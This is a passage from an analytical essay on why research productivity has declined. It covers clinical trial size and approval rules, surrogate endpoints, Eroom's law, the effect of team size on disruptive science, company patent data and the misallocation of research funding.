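Osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause, is an example of a disease where biology causes most of the delay. Scientists have an unusually reliable animal model for it. Rats lose bone much as women do when their ovaries are removed, and their response to a drug is a good guide to women's. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet she counts only two drug candidates in late-stage development.

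Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for cheaper and faster trials, blames the size of Phase III trials. These typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. They have to be this large because researchers are counting fractures, which are uncommon even in high-risk patients.

Suppose a new drug reduces fractures by a quarter compared with existing treatment. By a standard statistical formula, a trial needs about 510 fractures to have a 90% chance of detecting this. If 1.5% of participants break a bone each year (a made-up but plausible rate), then:

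participants × years of follow-up = 510 ÷ 0.015 = 34,000

The company could follow about 11,300 people for three years or 6,800 for five. Instant ethics approval would not change either number. Better drug candidates would not save much money either, unless they also prevented more fractures. If every drug that entered Phase III succeeded, instead of 83.7% of them, the Phase III cost of each successful drug would fall by only 16%.

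The regulator could shorten these trials by accepting a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone density, which a scan can measure long before enough fractures have occurred to show whether a drug works. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to qualify it. She lists several obstacles, including data scattered among companies, an opaque regulatory process, and weak incentives to pay for a measure that competitors could use for free. Some of the delay that looks biological is partly institutional, because regulators decide what evidence a trial must provide.

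Surrogate endpoints can also mislead. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride greatly increased the bone density of patients' spines, but these patients had more fractures elsewhere than those on a placebo. A regulator that relied on bone density alone would have approved a harmful treatment. Pooling data from many trials, as the advocates of bone density did, is a sensible way to reduce this risk, but it takes years.

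Long trials also influence which diseases companies study. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers differ in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%.

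Companies may have reasons besides trial costs to avoid developing osteoporosis drugs. Cheap generics are already available, which limits what a new drug could earn. These generics also make trials larger, because a new drug has to improve on a treatment that works.

### Approval in the United States, Australia and Britain

An American company usually has to file an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people. The application contains laboratory and animal test results, details of how the company makes the drug, and the trial protocol. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but an ethics board must also approve it. Teslo argues that the two reviews overlap.

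In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee with scientific and toxicological expertise approves them. The company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect the trial or stop it. Teslo says Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast as American ones, though her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA's 30-day wait is too short to explain a gap of many months, so much of any advantage would have to come from the Australian application taking less work to prepare. Nobody has shown that Australian participants come to more harm, but serious accidents in early trials are so rare that a comparison would need a very large number of trials.

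Britain has moved part of the way in this direction. Since 2022, companies have made a single application to the medicines regulator and an ethics committee, which issue a joint decision. New regulations that took effect in April 2026 made this arrangement law and gave some lower-risk trials a notification route. The government aimed to cut the time to set up a commercial trial from about 250 days to 150. Faster central decisions alone are unlikely to achieve that, because each hospital still has to confirm that it has the staff and facilities. The British hospital that waited 535 days in the brain-injury study needed local permission after the national decision.

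Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments shows how fast a trial can go from protocol to results. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. By mid-June it had recruited more than 11,000 people in over 170 hospitals and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

Quick approval was only part of the reason. The organisers tested existing drugs, so they already knew a lot about safety. They kept the forms short and took much of their data from routine health records. Other trials could use these methods, but most would not have hospitals full of suitable patients or a main outcome that could be measured within 28 days, as death was here. An osteoporosis trial with the same approvals and short forms would still have to wait years for fractures.

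### The case for the gates and the cost of delay

Ethics boards and drug regulators have much of their power because earlier scientists and companies did serious harm. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched the course of syphilis in about 400 Black men in Alabama without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded with the 1974 law that led to today's ethics boards. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died from a medicine that its manufacturer had dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it for safety. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Biosafety committees for genetic engineering, by contrast, began as a precaution. NIH issued the guidelines that led to them in 1976, after scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss what might go wrong. But laboratory accidents can kill. In 1978,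 about a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died.

Sometimes the delay itself protected people. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for more data on the sedative thalidomide. While she held up its approval, doctors elsewhere discovered that it caused severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law again, requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

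The harm from delaying a good treatment is harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. RECOVERY allows a rough estimate. NHS England calculated that dexamethasone had saved about a million lives worldwide by March 2021, nine months after the trial's result. If the trial had needed 255 days to enrol its first patient, like the heart trials, and then run at its actual speed, the result would have come in February 2021 and most of that benefit would have been lost. This overstates the likely harm, since researchers elsewhere were also testing steroids and would probably have found the effect sooner. The case is also extreme, because the drug was cheap and reduced deaths from a disease with millions of patients.

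For a typical study, the harm from waiting for approval depends on what researchers do in the meantime. A team that starts one study a year and waits six months for each approval gets its results six months late, but it can still finish one study a year if it works on other projects while it waits. The harm is greater when the team has to keep paying idle staff or can't design the next experiment until it has the results of the last one. Early drug trials often have to run in sequence because researchers use each round of human data to improve the drug or the dose.

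### Eroom's law and which delays have grown

Drug development became much more expensive while regulation expanded. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). The number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. The fivefold fall that Bloom and colleagues found is smaller partly because their data start in 1970 and they divide spending by wages.

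Drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while companies' spending grew enormously. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, although many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases and so have fewer potential patients.

Scannell attributes the decline in drug R&D productivity only partly to regulation. The 2012 article listed a "cautious regulator" as one of four main causes, alongside competition from existing drugs, undisciplined spending and too much faith in mass screening of molecules. A later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives most weight to the growing stock of cheap generics, whose share of US prescriptions rose from about a third in 1994 to over 90%. A new drug has to beat these generics to be worth developing, so companies have turned to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where animal and laboratory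 models are bad at predicting what will work in people. Good models become commercially useless once they have led to good generics, which may be part of what happened to the rat model of osteoporosis.

Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s used many patients as "experimental material", which may have been extremely productive but would cause horror today. Most people would accept a fall in productivity caused by ethics rules that prevent this. The productivity measure also counts an approval from 1955, when companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked, as equal to one from 2010, so it leaves out the much better evidence that part of the extra money has bought.

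The standard of proof for new drugs has clearly risen since 1950. There is much less evidence that the administrative steps have become slower. In the heart trials, most of them got faster:

| Median days | Trials begun 2004–2007 | Trials begun 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and related approval, all sites | 149 | 105 |
| Sites using a central board | 92 | 71 |
| Sites using a local board | 161 | 181 |
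| Signed contract | 167 | 119 |
| From permission to recruit to the first patient | 64 | 70 |
| Whole start-up | 267 | 237 |

Local boards became slower, but the share of sites using a central board rose from 20% to 59%, which more than offset the delay. The sites that kept local boards may also have been slower to begin with. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the later trials may have started faster because most took place in outpatient clinics, so the improvement may not reflect better administration. These figures cover one coordinating centre and stop before the single-board rule, so they can't rule out slower approvals since then. But they are evidence against the idea that ethics review and contracts steadily slowed trials while Eroom's law still held.

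## Growing teams and the cost of coordination

Even when a project has funding and approvals, its members must divide the work, keep one another informed and agree on what the results mean. Research teams have grown. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000, and the average number of inventors on a US patent rose from 1.7 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2000.

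Author lists have continued to grow. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) analysed 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 and found increases in all 23 fields they examined. The average number of authors rose from 2.6 to 4.6 in computer science and is now above six in medicine.

Team papers also get more citations. In science and engineering they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000, and self-citation explains little of the gap. But if four people spend as much time on one paper as they would have spent on four solo papers, doubling the citations per paper still leaves them with only about half as many in total.

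### What coordination costs

Every pair of people in a team may need to talk to each other. For a team of n people:

possible links = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A team of 4 has 6 possible links between pairs of members and a team of 12 has 66, so tripling the team multiplies the links by eleven. As a hypothetical example, suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and each link takes an hour a week from both people. If every pair is linked, each member spends 3 of those 40 hours on coordination in the team of 4, and 11 in the team of 12.

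| Team size | Possible links | Hours of coordination per person | Hours of research, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 148 |
| 12 | 66 | 11 | 348 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 420 |
| 30 | 435 | 29 | 330 |

Beyond about 20 people, each new member takes up more of the team's time than they add. Well before that point, three separate teams of 4 would do 444 hours of research a week, compared with 348 for one team of 12. The single team is better only if the project needs all 12 people together, or if working together makes each hour at least 28% more productive.

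Hierarchy reduces the number of links. If one leader deals separately with the other eleven members, the team needs only 11 links, but the leader spends 11 hours a week on them and can become a bottleneck. A modular team, split into three groups of four whose leaders confer, needs 21 links. This works well when the team can specify each group's task in advance, as when one laboratory sequences samples and another analyses the data, but badly when a surprising result in one group changes what the others should do, which happens often in exploratory research.

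Coordination probably takes more of scientists' time than it used to, because teams have grown. The effect on the average scientist may still be modest. On the assumptions in the table, growth from 1.9 to 3.5 authors would cut each person's research time by about 4%. If each link took five hours a week instead of one, the cut would be 23%. Many scientists belong to several teams at once, which adds links. But even a loss several times larger than 4% would be small next to the 41-fold fall in research productivity.

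### Small teams and disruptive work

Team size may also affect what kind of research people do. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) calculated the disruption index of 24 million papers from 1954 to 2014, 2.5 million US patents and 26,900 software projects on GitHub. For software, they counted copying another project's code as a citation.

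Two well-known physics papers illustrate the measure. A paper on self-organised criticality, which started new lines of research, scored 0.86. A paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted decades earlier, scored −0.58 because later authors nearly always cited it together with earlier work. It still earned a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant. To check the measure further, the team asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The average score was in the top 2% for the papers they called disruptive and in the bottom 13% for those they called developing.

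Among solo papers, 8.6% ranked in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Ten-author teams were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but they tended to build on recent, popular work. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The main exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work in conference proceedings that the database leaves out.

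*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a preprint, compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes to test whether small teams simply attract more original people. The comparison used records for 38 million authors and adjusted for year and broad field. The same people did less disruptive work in larger teams, and the preprint estimated that nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained in this comparison.

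The check rules out fixed differences between people, but not differences between projects. A scientist may discuss a speculative idea with one colleague and join twenty others to collect data on an established question. Team size would then correlate with disruption without affecting it.

Among 477,702 papers that credited one of five government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This could be because grant panels are cautious, or because applicants propose safe projects or feel bound to follow the plan they submitted. Giving small teams more grants may therefore do little to increase disruptive research if funders select and manage projects as they do now.

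### Hierarchy and distance

Teams of the same size can differ in how many members lead the research. In 2022 Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans used nearly 90,000 statements about who did what on a paper to separate the people who led the research from those who supported it, and then estimated these roles for some 16 million other papers. Teams with a smaller share of leaders produced work that was less novel and more often developed existing ideas. The same person, on teams of the same size, did more disruptive work when more members helped lead it. If hierarchy saves coordination time, it may do so partly by leaving most of the team out of decisions about what to study.

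Distance seems to have a similar effect. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu reported in *Nature* in 2023 that teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive papers and patents than teams in one place. Remote members tended to work together on technical tasks late in a project, and less often on conceiving the idea.

Petersen and colleagues criticise the statistical checks in the remote-work study for separating papers only by whether they appeared before or after 2000 and whether they had one author or more, and for ignoring the length of reference lists. The study contrasted Watson and Crick's highly disruptive 1953 paper on DNA with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which had a negative disruption score. But the DNA paper cited 6 works and the genome paper cited 452.

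### Whether reference lists create the pattern

Larger teams cite more works, and long reference lists tend to lower the disruption index. Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and adjusted for the number of references and citations. After this adjustment, disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 of a standard deviation between teams of 2 and 25. They add that most papers have nearly the same score, so the 2019 study made small differences look large by ranking papers in percentiles.

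Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, attribute that analysis's result to its five-year limit on citations. With the same adjustments, they also found that larger teams looked more disruptive after five years, but the result reversed when they counted citations for ten years or more. They argue that small teams' papers take longer to attract attention. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* tested many defensible combinations of data and statistical methods. It found a consistent advantage for small teams, but the advantage was so small that it may not matter in practice.

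*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reopened the dispute in October 2026. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until their lists were as short as those of solo-authored papers. Disruption scores then rose with team size. Deleting references raises scores, as Huang and Xie acknowledge, so this method may favour large teams. They present the exercise as a way to diagnose problems with the index, not to measure the effect of large teams.

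They also propose a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. By this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the standard index.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply that the new index counts almost any highly cited paper as disruptive. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a discovery, and one of its references has only 100 citations in total. At most 100 papers can cite both, so the discovery's score against that reference is at least (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, which raise the paper's average score. The Bose–Einstein paper scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107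 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

This is a serious flaw in an index meant to tell disruption from development, and it probably explains much of the index's success at identifying prizewinners. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were still more likely than solo authors to write strongly developing papers. This comparison doesn't show that teams write fewer highly disruptive papers, the more worrying part of the 2019 result.

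Large teams probably do more to extend recent work, but the evidence that they produce fewer breakthroughs is weak. Sobkowicz treats the growth of teams as a shift from breakthroughs towards incremental results. For that conclusion to hold, the effect would have to be larger and better established than it is in these studies, and team size would have to be its cause.

### Why teams have grown

Specialisation is the best general explanation for the growth of teams. In Benjamin Jones's model, scientists who each master a smaller share of their field need more collaborators. This fits the growth of teams in fields where people work mainly with ideas or data. Between 1955 and 2000, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% in mathematics and from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences.

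Expensive shared equipment explains why some teams are enormous, since a particle accelerator needs hundreds of people to build and run it. Splitting such a team into small groups would mean fewer meetings, but no group could do the experiment alone. Shared equipment can't explain why teams have also grown in mathematics.

Universities also reward scientists for adding names to papers. The usual counts of papers and citations give every author full credit, so adding an author takes almost no credit away from the others. If four scientists each write one paper alone but put all four names on every paper, each can list four publications instead of one, although nobody has done any more research.

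Honorary or "gift" authors are people named on a paper to which they contributed little, such as a head of department or a junior colleague who needs publications. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1998 study that found the practice was already common in medical journals. Some journals now ask authors to state what each person did, using a standard list of 14 roles, but author lists have kept growing.

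It is hard to say how much of the growth each cause explains. Cunningham and colleagues looked at five computing journals and found longer author lists in those that combine several disciplines, as expected if specialisation makes teams larger. But author lists also grew in the single-discipline journals, so the spread of interdisciplinary work can't be the whole explanation.

### Papers per author and science per author

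Cunningham and colleagues found that the average number of papers per author per year rose between 2000 and 2020. But when they split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, output per author fell by about 10%. They suggest that collaboration takes more effort than it used to, or that gift authorship has spread. They suspect that gift authorship explains much of the decline, because the internet should have made collaboration easier.

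The measure is less informative about gift authorship than it seems. The shares of credit for each paper add up to one, so the average is simply:

output per author = number of papers ÷ number of different people who published that year

For the four scientists, this gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1 whether they share authorship or not. Adding a professor who has already published that year changes nothing, because the professor is already counted. Measured output falls only if they add someone who would not otherwise have published, such as a student. It then drops to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, even though the research is the same. The 10% decline could therefore come from laboratories naming students and technicians as authors when they once thanked them in a footnote, a change that may be fairer.

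Scientists may also put more work into each paper. Reference lists and abstracts have grown longer, and a paper that reports five experiments may contain more science than two papers that report one each. Fewer papers per author would then be compatible with the same amount of science, or more. To tell a real loss of research time from longer author lists, researchers would need to measure the work itself:

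| Evidence | If coordination takes more time | If papers only list more names |
|---|---|---|
| Time diaries | Scientists spend more hours coordinating as teams grow | Little change |
| Payroll records | More paid hours for a comparable result | Similar hours, more authors |
| Accounts of who did what | Most authors did substantial work | Many authors did little |
| Universities start dividing credit among authors | Most author lists stay long | Author lists shrink and research output holds steady |

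Each of these has weaknesses, because authors are unlikely to admit that a colleague did nothing, and harder problems would also raise the number of paid hours per result. A funder could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning similar projects to teams of different sizes, giving each team the same total paid hours, and asking reviewers who don't know the team sizes to judge the results.

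## How much of the slowdown these frictions can explain

Even without better records of how scientists spend their time, rough arithmetic can put an upper limit on how much of the slowdown each friction explains. The calculations below assume the history most favorable to an institutional explanation, in which the friction did no harm in the 1930s and had grown to its largest estimated size by the 2000s. They use figures given earlier, and the resulting limits are not published estimates.

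### A ceiling for each friction

If a friction wastes a share f₀ of research effort at the start of a period and a share f₁ at the end, then:

fall in research productivity = (1 − f₀) ÷ (1 − f₁)

In the 2018 workload survey, American faculty spent about 44% of their federal research time on proposals and administration. If that share had started at zero, its rise would have cut research productivity by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.56, or 1.8. This is about 16% of the 41-fold decline across the US economy, measured on a logarithmic scale because successive losses multiply. Producing the whole decline would take more than six compounded losses of this size.

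| Friction | Largest loss | Fall in productivity | Share of the 41-fold decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched leaders | 28% | 1.4-fold | 9% |
| Grant panels' bias against novelty | 35% | 1.5-fold | 12% |
| Proposals and administration | 44% | 1.8-fold | 16% |
| Unusable research | 85% | 6.7-fold | 51% |

The first two rows are especially generous because they are based on the assumptions that removing dominant leaders would raise output in every field by 38% and that all progress comes from the novel proposals that panels mark down. The last row uses Chalmers and Glasziou's estimate for medical research. With the milder figure of 72%, based on flawed studies keeping half their value, the share of the decline explained drops to 34%.

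Multiplied together, the four losses come to a 25-fold fall, nearly nine tenths of the decline on a logarithmic scale. That is far too high, because it assumes that none of the frictions existed at the start. Scientists in the 1930s also had to ask for money and write reports, and some of their studies were badly designed or never published. If administration already took 20% of their time and 70% of research was already unusable, the two largest ceilings fall from 16% to 10% for administration and from 51% to 19% for waste. These starting values are guesses, but statistical power has been flat since 1960, which suggests that waste may not have grown at all.

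The losses from paperwork and from wasted research also overlap. Some studies are badly designed because scientists are short of time, so cutting paperwork would also reduce waste. Multiplying the two therefore counts part of the loss twice.

The largest figures are for academic research, while most of the effort in the economy-wide measure is company research and development. If universities did a fifth of all research (a hypothetical share), a 44% loss there would reduce total effort by 9%, which would explain about 2.5% of the decline. The harm to companies that build on university discoveries is not included in this estimate and could be much larger.

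A different measure of the decline would hardly change the percentages. Bloom and colleagues' ninefold figure allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. But if they do, losing some of their time also matters less, so administration could explain at most about 13% of the decline and waste at most about 43%.

With more realistic starting points, administration and waste together probably explain between a tenth and a third of the long decline. The lower end is more likely if unreliable research is as old a problem as it seems.

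### Declines in companies and in other countries

Research productivity has also fallen in American companies, where researchers don't need a grant review panel's approval and few careers depend on citations. Comparing countries is another way to test whether American rules are responsible for the slowdown.

In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020), Boeing and Hünermund applied Bloom and colleagues' method to companies in Germany and China, comparing each firm's research productivity in consecutive decades. The German data run from 1992 to 2017 and include many small private firms. The Chinese data cover publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019.

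| Measure of growth | Germany, change in research productivity per year | China, change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | −7.8% | −27.3% |
| Employment | −7.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | −2.4% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | −3.7% | – |
| Stock market value | – | −29.3% |
| Average | −5.2% | −23.8% |

Research productivity in Germany halves about every 13 years, as it does in the United States. China's fell much faster, mostly because its companies took up research so quickly. Their effective number of researchers grew by about 22% a year, and no plausible acceleration in sales could have matched that. The share of listed Chinese firms doing any research rose from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second. China's research productivity fell by only 7.3% a year between the first and second halves of the 2010s, much closer to the German and American rates.

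Only 1,121 of 64,902 German firms and 516 of 3,947 Chinese firms had enough data for the sales comparison. Following Bloom and colleagues, Boeing and Hünermund also excluded any decade in which a firm's output shrank on average, assuming that something other than innovation caused the decline. This removes many cases in which research may have achieved nothing.

*Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, a later OECD essay by the same two economists, adds that a firm can grow by taking customers from rivals, which looks the same in the data as growth from a useful discovery. Firms also benefit from technology that others develop, so if less of it has been reaching them, their own research will seem to have become less productive.

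German and Chinese companies don't apply to NIH or need approval from American ethics boards, so the similar German decline is evidence against any explanation that depends on one country's rules. It is weaker evidence against frictions in general, because companies everywhere draw on the same international science, and universities in many countries have adopted similar ways of judging researchers. Large companies may also have frictions of their own. Boeing and Hünermund found that bigger firms with generous research budgets accounted for most of Germany's average decline, which could mean that large research departments are badly run or that they work on harder problems.

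Boeing and Hünermund also considered institutions relevant. They warned that China's increasingly inward-looking and state-directed innovation policy could make its research productivity fall faster than other countries'.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

These calculations all treat slow growth as a sign that research yields fewer ideas, but growth can be slow for other reasons. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because the farmers haven't heard of them or consider them too risky. Crop yields would stagnate, and the breeders would seem to have become less productive by Bloom and colleagues' measure.

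In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. They linked American patents to confidential Census records of nearly all private employers between 1977 and 2021. To measure research input, they used companies' reported spending. Because surveys miss many smaller firms, they also used the payroll of laboratories and of offices that do professional or management work.

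| Measure, all firms | Late 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research (late 1970s = 1) | 1 | about 1.5 |
| Extra patents associated with 10% more research spending | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Extra growth in sales per worker associated with 10 points more growth in a firm's patents | 1.2 points | 3.7 points |

Neither step seems to have weakened. The part of companies' growth unrelated to their own patents did decline, especially after the early 2000s. Between 2007 and 2012, for example, patenting firms' sales fell by 6%, although their new patents alone predicted a 2% rise. Over the full period, 1977 to 2017, patents predicted 19 of the 70 percentage points of sales growth.

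Part of the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues arises because the teams studied different firms. Among listed companies, patents per research dollar fell, as older studies had found. But these companies' share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55%, as invention moved from manufacturing towards software, professional services and other industries. A study limited to listed companies would miss much of that shift.

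#### Patents as a measure of ideas

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention. Companies keep some inventions secret and take out some patents mainly to obstruct competitors, and the patent office may have become easier to satisfy. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted how often other firms cited the patents, and how many patents were "breakthroughs", meaning that their wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Both measures were higher relative to research spending at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged in the middle and then fell back.

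Fort and colleagues argue that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth would have weakened. This is a reasonable defence, but the link is only a correlation, and a thriving firm might patent more and sell more for the same reason. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of their paper also found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen. The essay presents this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than they used to, but it could equally mean that the patents themselves are worth less.

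The results are less uniform than the paper's title implies. Fort and colleagues tested 18 combinations of patent measures and research inputs for a decline in patenting after adjusting for changes in a firm's research. They found a clear decline in only two, but one was the most conventional, patents granted relative to research spending.

#### Counting ideas and counting growth in ideas

The two papers also define research productivity differently. Bloom and colleagues use a growth rate, while Fort and colleagues count new patents. Suppose 100 researchers produce 10 patents a year when 100 patents already exist, and a generation later 300 researchers produce 45 a year when 900 exist. New patents per researcher rise from 0.10 to 0.15 a year, but the growth rate of the patent stock falls from 10% to 5%, even with three times as many researchers.

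| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| New patents per researcher | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Yearly growth in the stock of patents | 10% | 5% |
| Growth per researcher | 0.10 points | 0.017 points |

Each researcher finds 50% more ideas, yet growth per researcher falls sixfold. This would count as progress if each idea adds a fixed amount to prosperity, but as a slowdown if each adds a percentage. Fort and colleagues accept that more patents need not mean faster growth in patents, but reply that the total stock of American patents did grow faster over the period they studied, with large ups and downs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and notes that they don't rise and fall together.

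#### Consequences for both explanations

If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the result undermines both main explanations of the slowdown since the 1970s, because neither harder problems nor paperwork and incentives have made companies' researchers worse at finding ideas. The problem would arise after the invention. Dominant companies may have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas, so fewer firms benefit from each one. This would also be an institutional failure, but grant reform would not address it.

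The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the point to AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, an economy could restore fast growth by adding enormous numbers of artificial researchers. But if ideas aren't the constraint, adding researchers of any kind may raise growth less than hoped. One of Fort's co-authors, Nathan Goldschlag, works at the group, so this isn't independent support for their paper.

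The paper's data limit how much it can overturn. They start in 1977, more than halfway through the period in which Bloom and colleagues found their 41-fold decline. They also cover companies, not universities, so academic science could have deteriorated without showing up in them, at least for a while. For academic research, a better starting point is how universities and funders divide their money among scientists.

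### Money and time in the wrong hands

Some scientists would achieve far more than others with the same grant. A funder that can't identify them loses output even if researchers lose no time to paperwork. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates the size of this loss among American professors.

Knowledge has no natural unit, so the study relied on what researchers would give up to get more resources. If one professor would accept a $10,000 pay cut for a larger research budget and another would give up only $1,000, the first probably expects to do more with the money, provided the two value their salaries and results similarly. In the survey, the median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative work.

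Bertolotti and colleagues fitted the answers to a model with this formula at its centre:

research output = productivity × funding^γ × research time^(1 − γ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of money relative to time. It differs between researchers and is presumably higher for a particle physicist than for a historian. Within each broad field, researchers at the 90th percentile of estimated productivity were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. The ratio was about 29 with narrower fields and more adjustments.

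They then used the model to search for a better division of guaranteed funding and duties, keeping each field's total research funding the same and letting researchers adjust their own hours. Output rose by 130% to 160%, and nearly all of the gain came from reallocating funding. Reallocating only teaching and administrative duties raised output by about 1%, though this doesn't show what abolishing some of those duties would do.

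Bertolotti and colleagues calculated that achieving the same 160% gain in output under the present allocation would take about 40% more total funding, or roughly $14 billion a year. Output rises by a larger percentage than funding because each researcher's guaranteed funding triples in this scenario, so researchers spend less time raising money and more on research.

These effects are very large, and Bertolotti and colleagues call them plausible upper bounds. The professors were answering hypothetical questions, and the study measures their productivity by their own beliefs about it, so overconfident scientists would appear more productive than they are. Only about 3% of the people invited completed the survey, although respondents' grants and publications resembled those of nonrespondents.

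A funder would also struggle to achieve the gain. On average, the researchers who already had more money or time were those who could use it best, and visible characteristics such as rank, age and type of work did little to identify who had too much or too little. Distributing money more evenly would help only to a point. Sobkowicz cites a 2013 study in which Fortin and Currie found less scientific impact per dollar among researchers with large grants. In the model's best allocation, research budgets vary about a fifth less than they do now but remain very unequal.

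The survey measures misallocation at one point in time. Misallocation of this size lowers productivity, but it can explain a decline only if it has grown. By the same generous method, a rise from perfect allocation to a 160% shortfall would reduce productivity 2.6-fold, or about 26% of the long decline. Adding this to the ceilings for grant panels and entrenched leaders would count some of the same misallocation twice, because both are ways money goes to the wrong people.

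### How losses could compound

All these ceilings include only the results that a lost hour or a rejected project would have produced directly. But discoveries also lead to other discoveries. Without the hot-spring bacterium, for example, PCR and much of the biology that depends on it might have remained slow and expensive. If frictions mainly discourage early exploration, as Bhattacharya and Packalen believe, the ceilings could be much too low.

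Suppose that scientists exhaust half of all promising fields each decade and would, without friction, open as many new ones, each growing out of an existing field. The number of promising fields then stays the same. If a friction prevents a share f of the new fields from opening:

fields next decade = fields now × (1 − f ÷ 2)

The table shows the effect a constant friction would have over seven decades, roughly the period of the 41-fold decline, if productivity is proportional to the number of promising fields.

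| Share of new fields lost | Fall in productivity, simple ceiling | Fall in productivity after seven decades of compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 44% | 1.8-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 85% | 6.7-fold | 48-fold |

Productivity falls every decade in this example even though the friction never gets worse, an exception to the rule that only a worsening friction can cause a decline. A 44% loss would then explain nearly half of the 41-fold fall instead of 16%, and an 85% loss would explain more than all of it.

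The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that new fields come only from old ones. In practice, fields also start with a new instrument, a company's product or a discovery in another country. If some start regardless of the friction, the number of promising fields eventually stops falling. Total research effort also rose 23-fold over the period, so even a system that discouraged most exploration could have had more people exploring than in the 1930s. If each of them found less, the remaining fields may have been harder to find.

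Patent data provide limited evidence that opening new fields matters. Fort and colleagues connect the surge in breakthrough patents in the late 1980s and 1990s with personal computers and the internet. Breakthroughs then became rarer as those technologies matured. They note that this pattern fits theories in which applied research gradually exhausts a field and basic research opens the next one.

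They also describe a possible way to offset a shortage of new fields, which is to combine existing discoveries. Pharmaceutical researchers are discovering fewer new chemical building blocks, but they are making up for it with drugs that combine known ones. Breakthrough patents had started to rise again by the end of the period, perhaps because companies were combining the computing inventions of the 1990s with other products. If scientists can keep doing this, the shortage does less damage than the table implies.

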